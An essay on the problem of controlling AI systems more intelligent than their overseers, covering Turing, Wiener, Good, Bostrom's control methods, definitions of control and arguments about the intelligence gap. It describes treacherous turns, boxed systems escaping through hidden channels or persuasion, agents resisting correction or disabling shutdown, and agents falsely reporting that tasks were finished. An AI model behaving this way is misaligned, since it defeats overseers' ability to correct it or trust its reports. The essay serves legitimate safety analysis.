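# Controlling machines more intelligent than their makers: the problem and its theoretical frameworks

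## How the question arose

The control problem is how to ensure that an agent more intelligent than its makers acts as they intend and stays open to their correction. An agent here is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of some aim, and the overseer is the person, group or system that tries to control it. People have long controlled things stronger and faster than themselves, such as horses and steam engines, but this case is unusual because the overseer understands less than the agent does.

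Suppose an engineer at a power company works with a system that plans the flow of electricity across a country. One evening the system proposes cutting off a substation within ten minutes. It gives reasons, but they involve thousands of quantities and she cannot follow them. Most of its earlier proposals turned out well. She could approve only the proposals she can check, but she would lose most of the system's value, which lies in the cases she cannot check. If she approves everything, she keeps formal control but no longer decides anything. Most of the theories in this subject are attempts either to find a third option or to show that there is none.

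### First warnings

In *Can digital computers think?*, a talk broadcast on the BBC's Third Programme on 15 May 1951, the British mathematician Alan Turing reasoned that a machine able to think might think better than people do (Turing, 1951). He allowed that people might keep such machines subservient, for instance by cutting the power at well-chosen moments, but said the species would still "feel greatly humbled". He pointed out that pigs or rats might in theory overtake us too, but that nobody worries about this because their intelligence has hardly increased in all the time we have lived with them. He thought the danger from machines was closer and expected it within a thousand years, if it came at all.

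In another talk of about the same date, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", Turing seemed to have stopped believing that people could keep control by switching off the power. He said that once machines began to think, they would soon outstrip people. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control", he concluded, and he credited the idea to *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's satirical novel of 1872. He also said that intellectuals who feared for their jobs would still have plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were trying to say.

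Turing went directly from predicting that machines would become more intelligent than people to predicting that they would take control. Scholars disagree about how far he was joking. Jack Copeland, who edited his papers, dismissed the prediction as comic-strip stuff, while others read it as satire with a serious point. Whether or not he was joking, the claim that greater intelligence would lead to control needs an argument.

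Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned in 1949 that any independence people give a learning machine also gives it room to defy them (quoted in Vice). Wiener (1960) made the full argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, where he disputed the belief that nothing comes out of a machine unless somebody put it in, and that its makers can therefore always step in and change its course.

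Wiener's counterexample was checkers. The simplest checkers program assigns fixed numerical weights to factors such as the value and mobility of the pieces, and plays the move with the highest total. A learning program occasionally stops playing, reviews its record of past games, calculates which weights best fit the games that were won, and resumes play with those weights. After 10 to 20 hours of this, he reported, such programs were markedly better than the people who had written them, using weights that nobody had programmed in.

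From here Wiener's argument is mostly about time. He granted that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build eventually, but that understanding may arrive long after the machine has finished its task, too late for criticism to be useful. A driver with a working brake still hits the wall if he reacts too slowly. Wiener also compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient may have sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand because no signals reach him about the position of his limbs. Similarly, an overseer with a working off switch cannot use it properly without timely information about when to press it. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

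As Wiener said, this argument requires only that the machine be faster than its overseer, not more intelligent. That makes the argument hard to dismiss, but it also suggests that requiring the machine to wait for approval would solve much of the problem, at least when the overseer could understand the proposal given time.

His other argument does depend on intelligence. A slaveholder wants his slave to be clever enough to be useful, but also to obey. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", Wiener wrote, adding that a learned Greek slave must often have controlled his less intelligent Roman master. The analogy is flawed because the Greek had aims of his own before he was enslaved, whereas a machine gets its aims from its makers.

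The same article contains material for a reply, that makers are bad at handing over aims. Wiener discussed stories in which magic grants a wish literally and ruins the wisher. He also considered a machine trained for nuclear war. Nobody can train it on real nuclear wars, so the training would have to use a war game, and if the game's scoring departs from what the country really wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. People who cannot interfere with a machine once it is running should therefore be sure that they have given it the purpose they really want. Researchers now call an agent aligned when its aims match those its makers intend. Alignment is one route to control, but an overseer might also control a badly aligned agent by limiting what it can do.

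### Whose intentions?

The most direct reply, published in *Science* on 16 September 1960, came from Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a checkers program that learned to beat him. In the passage printed in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he insists that a machine is no genie and has no will, and that, malfunctions aside, nothing comes out of it that did not go in. He says any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that the machine derives from those by following the programmer's rules. He argues that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

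Samuel was right that a computer does not rebel in the way a slave does, and his reply answers Butler's novel fairly well. It is a weaker answer to the bottle factory example, where every intention is the owner's and the machine ruins him by carrying it out. Samuel also seems not to have noticed how much he conceded with the phrase "subsidiary intentions", because a programmer may write the rules without knowing what follows from them. His own program had found weights that he could not have supplied. Much later, theorists based the case for danger on this kind of derived intention. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final aims share useful subgoals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. A machine could arrive at those subgoals by following rules, with no will of its own in Samuel's sense.

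Samuel did not change his mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981) wrote a commentary for the mathematician P. R. Masani on an older paper by Wiener. In it he complained of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession" with automation and regretted that Wiener had not lived to see his fears prove "largely unjustified".

In the older paper, which Samuel dates to 1952, Wiener had taken a position close to Samuel's. He wrote that the dangers of machines came from human stupidity given material form, and that machines had no independent will because they were far less complex than people. By 1981 Samuel could see that computers had closed much of that gap, but he thought the conclusion still held because computers had done a great deal of good. They had, but they were still far less capable than their users at most things,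 so their record is weak evidence about machines that are more capable than their users.

### The last invention

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, more or less assumed that machines would overtake people, and asked what would happen next. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) pointed out that a good enough machine could design a better one, which would set off an "explosion". He thought the result might be Utopia or the end of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people.

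Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good sketched a route to machines more intelligent than their makers. He supposed that the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times more, and one with that of a baby Newton only a few per cent more than that. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it for a better design. He guessed that all this would happen by 1978.

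Good also answered the claim that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to do. He thought this claim had been useful for explaining early computers to newcomers, but was becoming less convincing now that programs played draughts and proved theorems, sometimes with better proofs than their programmers would have found. To the objection that a machine cannot have motives because it feels neither pleasure nor pain, he replied that a homing missile behaves as if it had motives, and added that machines might be able to feel after all. He proposed that there should eventually be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict.

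Good noted in that essay that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, so he proposed letting it improve itself instead. This suggestion reads strangely today, because a machine's resistance to being replaced should already worry its makers, and his remedy would make that machine more capable.

The third version, and the one people remember, is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was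 "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good favoured building such a machine early because he thought human survival depended on it. Yet his condition is nearly circular. The makers need the machine's advice to control it, but they can rely on that advice only if the machine is already under control, or at least honest with them. An overseer who cannot follow the machine's reasoning about electricity is unlikely to follow its reasoning about how to restrain machines. The makers could escape this circle only if they had a way to check the advice that was easier than coming up with it themselves.

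### The control problem gets its name

These remarks stayed scattered for decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned them into a research question in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined a superintelligence as an agent that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. He described building one as involving two principal–agent problems, the economists' term for the difficulties of getting someone else to act on your behalf. First, a sponsor who pays developers to build a system has to make sure that they serve the sponsor's interests. Standard management methods apply here because people are managing people. Second, the project has to make sure that the system it has built does not harm the project's interests. Bostrom called this second problem the control problem and thought it needed new techniques.

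Engineers usually make a technology such as a drug or an aircraft safe by testing it on a small scale and widening its use step by step as they build up a record. Bostrom argued that this method could fail with a superintelligence because it can plan. If its aims differ from its makers', it has reason to behave well for as long as they can stop it. He called the moment when it stops behaving well the treacherous turn. If such turns are possible, a good record is weak evidence of safety, and the makers must have a working method of control before the system becomes superintelligent. The argument does not establish that any given system hides its aims, only that a clean record would look the same whether or not it did.

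Bostrom divided the possible methods into two families, each with four members. Capability control limits what the agent can do, and motivation selection shapes what it wants.

| Family | Method | What the makers do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability control | Boxing | Let the system affect the world only through a few restricted channels |
| Capability control | Incentive methods | Arrange its surroundings so that cooperation serves its own aims |
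| Capability control | Stunting | Hold down its mental faculties or its access to information |
| Capability control | Tripwires | Monitor and test it, with an automatic shutdown at signs of danger |
| Motivation selection | Direct specification | Write out in full the aims or rules it should follow |
| Motivation selection | Domesticity | Give it modest aims, so that it seeks only small effects |
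| Motivation selection | Indirect normativity | Specify a procedure by which it works out the right aims |
| Motivation selection | Augmentation | Start from a mind with acceptable motives and raise its intelligence |

Capability control soon runs into the engineer's dilemma, because a perfectly sealed box would be safe but useless. Once people read the system's answers, it has a channel to the outside, and those people can be persuaded. Physical sealing is also harder than it looks. Bostrom gives the example of a machine without arms or an internet connection that sends radio signals by shuffling the electrons in its own circuits. A metal cage would block the signals, but only if someone thought to build one, and nobody knows how many similar gaps remain.

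One incentive method gives the system the final goal of receiving "reward tokens", secret number sequences that its makers hand out one at a time for as long as it cooperates. The makers cap its total utility, so that the first token brings 99% of the maximum, the second 99% of what is left, and so on. Suppose that cooperation carries less than a 1% risk of losing the next token, that any attempt at revolt carries at least a 2% risk, and that a system that loses the token ends up with nothing. If the maximum is 1, cooperation is worth more than 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, while revolt is worth at most 0.98, even if a successful revolt would bring the maximum. The system therefore cooperates, though the margin may be as small as about one ten-thousandth of the maximum.

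The margin is thin, and the argument depends mostly on its assumptions. The system must trust people to keep providing the tokens, though people have an inconsistent record of honoring such arrangements. It must also see no safer way of seizing the tokens. And the makers must be able to tell whether the system is serving their interests, which is difficult when it is more intelligent than they are.

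With motivation selection, the makers do not have to outwit the system, since a system that does not want to escape does not need to be confined. The difficulty is specifying the intended goals precisely. Bostrom considered the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, from 1942, which forbids a robot to harm a human being or to allow harm through inaction. If this means that the robot should minimise the probability of harm to anyone, Asimov's other laws never apply, because some available action always changes that probability slightly. Goals stated as outcomes are no easier to specify. "Maximise pleasure over pain" requires a definition of pleasure in computer code, and a small mistake in it could lead the system to fill the universe with machinery that feels nothing. These difficulties make indirect normativity appealing. Under this approach, the makers might ask the system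 to achieve what they would have wished for after long and careful thought. That leaves most of the difficult thinking to the more intelligent system, much as Good's proviso did.

Many readers thought Bostrom had exaggerated the problem. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's guide to this part of the book, collects some of their replies. The reviewer Brian Clegg wanted more discussion of cutting off a machine's power, if necessary by shutting down the power station. Kevin Kelly regarded control as ordinary engineering, since people correct machines whose decisions they dislike, and he could hardly imagine engineers building one that nobody could alter. The economist Robin Hanson argued that shared institutions matter more than shared values, since our trust in our neighbours does not depend on being sure that they share our values.

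Clegg's plug is the same idea as Turing's power switch, and Wiener's ataxia patient is still the best answer to it, because the switch helps only someone who learns in time that it needs pressing. Kelly's argument is stronger where faults appear early and do limited damage, as they have for most of the history of engineering. Hanson's proposal depends on a rough balance of power, because courts and fines do not restrain a party stronger than everyone who might enforce them. Whether machines would keep such a balance is an open question. The guide's own concern about the first family of methods is that boxes, stunting and tripwires mostly delay the problem, and a less careful project may use the delay to overtake.

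The question has since become a practical one for the companies that build AI systems. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published the statement. No AI system of 2026 is a superintelligence, and developers can still test a model before release and hold it back if they dislike what they find.

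## What "control" and "more intelligent" mean

People who disagree about whether anyone could control a superintelligence often mean different things by "control", and some of these are much easier to achieve than others. For example, a developer that withholds a model it dislikes controls that model in one sense, though it may be unable to make the model do anything in particular.

### Dennett's definition

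The American philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a usable definition of control in *Elbow Room* (1984), his book on free will. A controls B when A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. Someone flying a model aeroplane by radio controls it because she can make it climb or turn left when she wants. She still controls the plane even though it cannot hover, because hovering is not one of its normal states.

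The most important word in the definition is "whichever". The pilot controls the plane only if it does what she wants and would have done something else if she had wanted that instead. More formally, A controls B over a set S of B's normal states if, for every state s in S, B would go into s if A wanted it to. Control therefore always has a scope. For the pilot, S is large, while for someone who holds only an off switch, it contains two states, running and stopped.

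Controlling an intelligent B, unlike controlling a model plane, requires that the controller's wants be her own. Suppose a system persuades its overseer every morning to want whatever it was going to do anyway. She always gets what she wants, but she doesn't control the system. Control also requires being able to find out which state B is in, which Wiener's patient with ataxia could not do.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines someone as in control if she can choose goals that are within her reach but would not come about anyway, and can then reliably achieve them. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does, and a lottery winner did not control the draw, because she could not win reliably. The definition does not refer to a particular thing being controlled, so controlling machines is not enough to be in control. A farmer may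 run every machine on his land perfectly and still go hungry because he cannot cook. People can also lose control in this sense without any machine gaining it, for instance if fake evidence generated by AI overwhelms the courts.

The control problem is about controlling an agent, so Dennett's definition fits it more closely. But people mostly want to control AI systems to keep getting the things they care about, which is control in Chin and colleagues' sense. Someone could have either kind of control without the other.

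### Relations that resemble control

People can predict, understand, influence or trust something without controlling it. Astronomers predict eclipses to the second but cannot change them. Seismologists understand why a fault slips but cannot stop it from slipping. Advertisers influence what the public buys but cannot make any particular shopper buy anything. A patient under anaesthetic trusts the surgeon but cannot control what happens.

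Alignment is harder to tell apart from control, because either way people get what they want. Suppose an aunt pays for her nephew to study medicine, and both of them want him to become a doctor. If he decided to become a painter instead, she would still pay only for medicine. Her aims match his, but his wishes make no difference to what she does. This difference would matter a great deal to a machine's makers if they found that they had stated their aims badly, or if they changed their minds.

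A person can also control something without being able to predict or understand it well. A taxi passenger who gives an address controls where the car goes without knowing the route, and people rode horses for thousands of years while knowing almost nothing about how a horse's brain works. These examples are encouraging, because an overseer less intelligent than a machine will have little ability to predict or understand it. But the passenger can see whether she has arrived, while the overseer may be unable to tell whether the machine has done what was asked.

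Influence and control differ in degree, and Chin and colleagues let context determine how reliable an influence must be to count as control. The social theorists Watson and Brezovec hold that outsiders can only "perturb" a political system, never command it. Chin and colleagues reply that someone who understands how a system responds, and can intervene in ways that reliably produce the results she wants, has control of it, if imperfectly. That seems right, and it matters here because shaping an agent's circumstances may be most of what a weaker overseer can do.

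### Four demands

Demands for control differ in how much of the agent's conduct must depend on the overseer's wishes. The table orders them by this scope, from weakest to strongest.

| Demand | What the overseer decides | What the overseer has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the agent | Whether it runs | When to stop it, and what stopping it will cost |
| Vetoing single actions | Whether each proposed action goes ahead | Whether that action is acceptable |
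| Correcting its aims | What it tries to achieve | Which outcomes she wants, and whether the agent has really adopted the correction |
| Directing it in detail | What it does at every step | Which action to take at every step |

The engineer at the power company can stop her system by pressing a button. But once the country depends on the system, she also has to know how to run the grid without it. To veto the proposal about the substation, she has to judge it on its merits within ten minutes, which she could not do.

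Correcting the system's aims is a stronger demand, but it requires less technical knowledge. She can tell the system to put hospitals before factories without knowing anything about substations, much as a legislature that could not set interest rates can give its central bank an inflation target. She does need a way to tell whether the system now has the aim she gave it or only behaves as if it did while she is watching.

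An intelligence gap more or less rules out directing the agent in detail while getting results as good as the agent's own. Someone who could name the best action at every step would be as good at finding actions as the agent, so there would be no gap. A less intelligent overseer can still dictate every step, but then the work will only be as good as her own, and she has little reason to use the agent.

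People who say that the control problem can or cannot be solved often don't specify which of these demands they mean. Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, assumes that solving the problem means being able to limit in some way what the machine can do, which a veto would achieve. Bostrom wanted the machine to realise its sponsor's goals, which is closer to the third demand. A proof that nobody could direct a superintelligence in detail would not show that nobody could stop it.

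### Meaningful human control

Philosophers writing about autonomous weapons had already faced a version of this problem. A soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on is formally part of the decision to fire, but hardly controls who dies. In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control", the term used in that debate. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different. Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and can appropriately be held morally responsible for what it does.

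Tracking is close to Dennett's definition, with reasons in place of wants, and a system can meet it while nobody is operating it. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) applies a similar test to human action. An intention controls the raising of an arm if the person would not raise it without the intention, and would raise it with the intention in other, similar circumstances. On this account, highly specific brain states are too fine-grained to act as "control variables" for what people do. If the same is true of machines, an overseer who can set an agent's goals has more control over it than one who can only adjust the numbers inside it, provided the agent's actions vary systematically with its goals.

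Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, reformulate both conditions for AI agents that carry out long tasks through many small actions. Their example is the head of a research group whose agent handles her correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If she approves every message, she loses the time the agent was supposed to save. If she only looks at overall patterns, she discovers some kinds of harm after they have happened. Over a week, the agent declines several meetings, each for a sensible reason, such as the slot being taken. But students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the refusals go to students she is supposed to supervise. She would never have agreed to that, and she could not have seen it from any single refusal.

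Baum and colleagues explain the failure with Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's distinction between proximal and distal reasons. Proximal reasons bear on a single action, such as braking now, and distal reasons are the plans, values and duties behind it. A self-driving car may respond to every reason to brake or merge and still ignore its driver's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. The correspondence agent likewise tracks the reasons for each refusal but misses her commitment to her students.

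Their remedy is for her to write down her distal reasons in a "normative agenda" before the agent starts work. It sets out what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, what it should weigh when the rules do not settle a case, and when it must hand a decision back to her. Afterwards she reviews what the agent did, finds what she forgot to say, and revises the agenda. A human assistant would need less written guidance, because he would pick up much of it from working in the group, and she could ask him whether he saw why the students mattered. Baum and colleagues think neither works reliably with an AI agent.

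In terms of the four demands, the agenda mostly serves to correct aims, and she keeps a veto over the cases that come back to her. The agenda does not itself make the agent comply, so Baum and colleagues rely on alignment and on containment, such as monitors that raise an alarm and restricted access to tools.

They acknowledge that a system can also track good reasons without being under anyone's control. The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp argued that a system under meaningful control must respond to reasons that really count in favour of an action, rather than to whatever motivates its owner. But if such a reason counts for everybody, the system's response to it does not show whose system it is. A perfectly benevolent machine might be in this position, as the aunt is. Baum and colleagues answer that the reasons in an agenda belong to a particular person because of her roles, such as supervisor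 of these students. This settles whose reasons they are, but only when such a person exists.

For tracing, they turn to a form of responsibility they call strict moral answerability. If the agent sends an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person, the head of the group owes those affected an explanation of why she set it up as she did, though she may not deserve any blame. She owes it even if she was not at fault and could not have foreseen that particular message, because she could have taken precautions earlier.

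Under a large intelligence gap, I would expect this kind of responsibility to outlast the understanding that tracing also requires.

Baum and colleagues say that the person in charge must be able to read the agent's records, and that a million justifications no human can get through do not count. They say nobody should deploy a system until its developers can meet such requirements. They also cite a red-teaming study (a test in which people try to make a system fail) in which agents reported finishing tasks, but the state of the computer showed that they had not. Somebody could check the computer in that case, but an agent much more capable than its overseer might leave records that she can read easily and that leave out what matters. She would still be answerable for what the agent did, even if she could not have prevented it.

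Tracing, however, requires her to understand what the agent can do, not to follow its reasoning. The owner of a chess program cannot explain its moves, but she knows that it produces only moves. Tracing can therefore work despite a very large gap if that gap is confined to a narrow domain.

### Kinds of intelligence gap

Here, "more intelligent" means better at finding actions that achieve an aim. Bostrom argued that a mind could greatly exceed ours by being faster, by being better in quality, or by consisting of a large number of minds working together.

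Rudnick illustrates speed with a person who thinks 10,000 times as fast as everyone else. While her chess opponent thinks for a minute, she has about a week to think. An overseer can cancel part of this advantage by making the agent wait for approval, but the agent would still have the equivalent of ten weeks to prepare for a decision ten minutes later.

Extra time does not make up for a lower quality of thinking. An ant will not learn chess however long it has, and Bostrom thought some tasks might be as far beyond people as chess is beyond ants. The comparison may overstate human limits, because people can often follow, step by step, a proof they would never have found, while an ant cannot follow any part of a chess game.

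Greater numbers can partly make up for lesser ability. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's leading chess player, played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves with advice from several strong young players. He won, but the game took four months. Human overseers have outnumbered most of the things they control, but they may not outnumber software, which is easy to copy.

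A gap may also exist in one domain and not in others. The domains that matter most for control are those an agent would use against its overseers, such as planning, persuasion, predicting what people will do and breaking into computers. A system that is better at chemistry than any chemist but worse at lying than a child is unlikely to outmanoeuvre its overseers, though it could be dangerous in other ways. A superintelligence by Bostrom's definition would be ahead in all of these domains.

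The agent should be compared with the overseer plus all the colleagues, instruments and programs she can rely on. An amateur with a modern chess program, for example, beats a world champion who has none, although the amateur is the weaker player. Rudnick's argument compares the machine with single humans, and a machine could surpass each of them without surpassing a large and well-equipped institution. But a tool only narrows the gap between overseer and agent if the overseer can trust it, and a tool nearly as capable as the agent raises the same question of control.

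### Alleged cases of the less intelligent in control

A thermostat has almost no intelligence, yet it controls a furnace. The person who sets the dial is really in control, through a device designed to produce the temperature she wants. The furnace is no more intelligent than the thermostat, so the example shows only that a simple device can control a powerful one. It carries over to machines that have no aims concerning the device that controls them, but a furnace that wanted to keep burning and could plan might cool the thermostat's sensor to avoid being shut off.

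Rudnick also discusses the fungus *Ophiocordyceps*, which makes an infected ant climb and bite onto a leaf, then kills it there and grows out of its body. Researchers found the fungus in the ant's muscles rather than its brain, so Rudnick thinks it works by capability control. The ant is more intelligent than the fungus, and he grants that the case refutes any general rule that only the more intelligent can limit the less intelligent. But the fungus has very little control by Dennett's definition, because it can drive the ant towards only one end. Its method evolved over a vast number of infections, most of which could fail without the fungus going extinct. Makers of machines have similar access, since they can change a system from the inside, but they would have to get the change right in far fewer attempts, and the system might notice it.

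Chess programs are a cleaner example. An amateur can switch off a program that would beat her in every game, even while she is losing to it. She is in control because the program can only make moves on a board, and none of them affects the switch. Making it better at chess would not change this. The example applies to any system whose actions and aims stay within a narrow domain, however capable it is there, but not to a system that makes plans about the wider world, including its own off switch.

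The case of a mother and her infant comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. In a BBC interview in December 2024, he said it was about the only example he knew of a more intelligent thing being controlled by a less intelligent one, and that evolution had put a lot of work into it. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed that developers give AI systems something like maternal instincts, so that the systems would still care about people after becoming more intelligent than them. He admitted he did not know how to do this technically.

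A crying baby can make its mother get out of bed, but it cannot drive her into whichever state it wants. She takes it to be vaccinated however loudly it screams, because she decides what is good for it. She comes to the cot mostly out of her own concern for the child, which the crying directs to a particular need. By the definitions above, this is alignment with a little influence, and Hinton's proposal is a form of motivation selection.

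That does not make it a bad proposal, since people might be content with a machine that really cared for them. Hinton argued that such machines would mostly not want to lose the instinct, just as a mother would not take a pill that made her indifferent to her child. This is attractive if the makers get the instinct right, but if they get it slightly wrong, the machine will resist correction for the same reason. Maternal care does not include corrigibility, an agent's disposition to accept shutdown and correction by its overseer, because mothers do not let infants correct their idea of what is good for infants. Evolution had a very long time to develop maternal care, which still sometimes fails.

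The human brain may be a better example. The hypothalamus, which is small and evolutionarily old, helps to produce hunger, thirst and sexual desire, and the much larger cortex works out how to satisfy them. The hypothalamus cannot plan a meal, but it has considerable influence over when a person starts thinking about one, so it controls aims rather than single actions. Engineers could copy this arrangement by having a simple, fixed component supply the signals from which a capable system learns what to pursue.

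The arrangement is imperfect, though. People fast, use contraception, take drugs that produce pleasure without any of the achievements it usually rewards, and, more recently, take medicines that reduce hunger. Finding these methods took many people working together over a long time, but the trend is discouraging, because people got better at getting around the older structures as they learned more about them. A machine that could edit its own code might learn to do the same much sooner.

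Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, used gorillas as the contrary case in *Human Compatible* (2019). About ten million years ago, the ancestors of gorillas also gave rise to the line that led to humans. Gorillas are much stronger than people, yet their survival now depends on what people decide. Russell's "gorilla problem" is the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are.

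Individual intelligence explains only part of the gorillas' position. A person alone and unarmed in a forest does not control a gorilla. People got the upper hand through numbers, tools and knowledge passed down over many generations, and capable machines could have all of these too. Most of the harm came from people wanting timber, farmland and meat, not from any wish to control gorillas. The gorillas still lost the ability to achieve their own goals, which is loss of control as Chin and colleagues define it. But the gorillas' ancestors did not design humans, choose their aims or test them before release. The example is therefore strong evidence about what happens when a more intelligent species appears and nobody has arranged anything in advance, but much weaker evidence about whether an advance arrangement could hold.

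## The argument that a less intelligent overseer must lose control

The worries of Turing, Wiener and Bostrom fit together into one argument with four premises:

1. To control an agent, an overseer must foresee the actions she would want to stop, or recognise them in time to stop them.
2. A sufficiently more intelligent agent has effective actions that its overseer can neither foresee nor recognise.
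3. If the agent's aims differ from the overseer's, it has reason to take some of those actions.
4. Nothing available to the overseer makes up the difference.

The argument concludes that an overseer loses control of any agent that is intelligent enough and has different aims from hers. On Dennett's definition, she has already lost control if the agent could evade her whenever it chose. An agent that could evade her and has a reason to, but never does, is therefore not a counterexample, so the dispute is about the premises.

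### Does control require foresight?

The example of the engineer with ten minutes to judge a proposal supports the first premise well. Unless she can tell which proposals she should stop, her veto is no more useful than one made at random.

On the other hand, people can often stop things they did not foresee. A fuse blows when too much current flows, whatever the cause, and a bank vault keeps out burglars whose plans the bank does not know. The engineer could have the hospitals wired so that the system has no switch that controls their power. She would then know, without understanding any proposal, that the hospitals will keep their power.

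Designing such barriers still requires foreseeing the kinds of action a machine might take, though not the particular actions. The builders of a vault don't need to predict a burglar's exact plan, but they do need to consider that one might come through the floor. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, illustrates this with noughts and crosses. Within the rules, even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. But a machine that could get online with an improvised radio, like the one in Bostrom's example, could offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent, so its options would extend beyond the moves on the board.

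The overseer must therefore still foresee the kinds of thing the agent can do, which is a weaker form of the premise. This is feasible for a system with few connections to the world, but gets harder with every connection people add to make it more useful.

### Predicting the result but not the moves

An overseer might also keep control if she could predict outcomes without predicting actions. Early in his career, the American science fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about a human being with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, saying "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge came to think that every writer who tries to imagine a greater intelligence runs into this problem. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky turned this into the principle that if you could predict exactly what a smarter agent would do, you would be that smart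 yourself.

The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in a chess match in 1997. Anyone who could predict its moves could play as well as it did by making the same moves, so its programmers, who played less well, could not predict them. They still knew that it would try to win and would probably succeed. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses the term for being less sure of an agent's actions but more sure of their outcome.

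Arbital uses an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue to explain the odd fact that you can predict a game's outcome better than its moves. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down how likely you think each legal move is. RandomBlue picks its moves at random with those probabilities. At every turn you have the same expectations about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's, yet you expect to beat RandomBlue and lose to Deep Blue. Your probabilities don't include your knowledge that Deep Blue chooses moves because they win. If RandomBlue makes a move you thought unlikely, you expect to win sooner, but if Deep Blue makes one, you conclude that the move has a strength you missed and that your position is worse than you thought.

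The Elo system, with which chess federations rate players, puts numbers on this. A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. If a player's opponent is rated D points above her, her expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

At a gap of 400 points, the weaker player's expected score is 1/11, or about 9%. At 800 points the exponent is 2, so E = 1/(1 + 100), or about 1%. Over a hundred games at that gap, she can expect roughly one win or two draws. She can therefore predict very confidently that she will lose the next game, although she cannot predict the stronger player's moves.

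Suppose that she hires this stronger player to play for her against people of her own standard. She can expect to score about 99% without understanding any of the moves. Vetoing the moves she disliked would only do harm, since most of her objections would be mistakes. If an overseer knows that an agent shares her aim, being able to predict the outcome may be enough for her to trust it with the moves.

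But suppose somebody has bribed the player to lose. The formula no longer predicts the result, because it is based on games that both sides were trying to win. A strong player can choose a losing move that looks like a deep sacrifice, and his employer will find out only when the game is over. The same strange move can be a good sign from an honest player and a bad sign from a bribed one. Vingean uncertainty therefore helps an overseer who knows the agent's aim, but it doesn't help an overseer who is unsure of that aim to catch a bad move.

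She could try to infer the agent's aim from its results. Arbital suggests that if an agent's past actions had consequences with a short common description, such as "White wins", we may guess that this was its goal and expect its future actions to have similar consequences. This works well in chess because games are short and losing one does little harm. It works badly when results take years or when one failure would be disastrous, and it fails against an agent that behaves well only while it is weak.

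### Actions that nobody would recognise

The second premise makes two claims. The first is that a more intelligent agent can take actions its overseer cannot foresee. This is close to true by definition, except where the overseer already knows the best play, as in noughts and crosses. The second is that the overseer couldn't recognise such an action on seeing it. This does not follow from the first, since chess players often see why a computer's move wins once it is on the board.

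Arbital supports the further claim with the example of showing people in the eleventh century a sketch of an air conditioner. They want a cooler house and would understand a plan to run river water over its walls, but the sketch would mean nothing to them because they don't know the physics behind the machine. A superintelligence might similarly use facts that nobody else has discovered, so its overseers could watch it draw up the whole plan without seeing what the plan was for.

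The example works only if nobody explains the machine or turns it on. Modern overseers can insist on explanations and trials. But an explanation from the agent is reliable only if the agent is honest, and a trial is no use if the action can't be undone.

Another defence of the argument rests on speed. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner is about half a minute for the masters. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out within a few years of his own time. He called this only "weak superhumanity", because the prisoner thinks faster than his masters but no better. *The Problem* (2024), a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, adds that transistors can switch at least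 ten million times faster than neurons fire. It also points out that the program AlphaGo Zero took three days to go from knowing nothing about Go to playing it better than any human.

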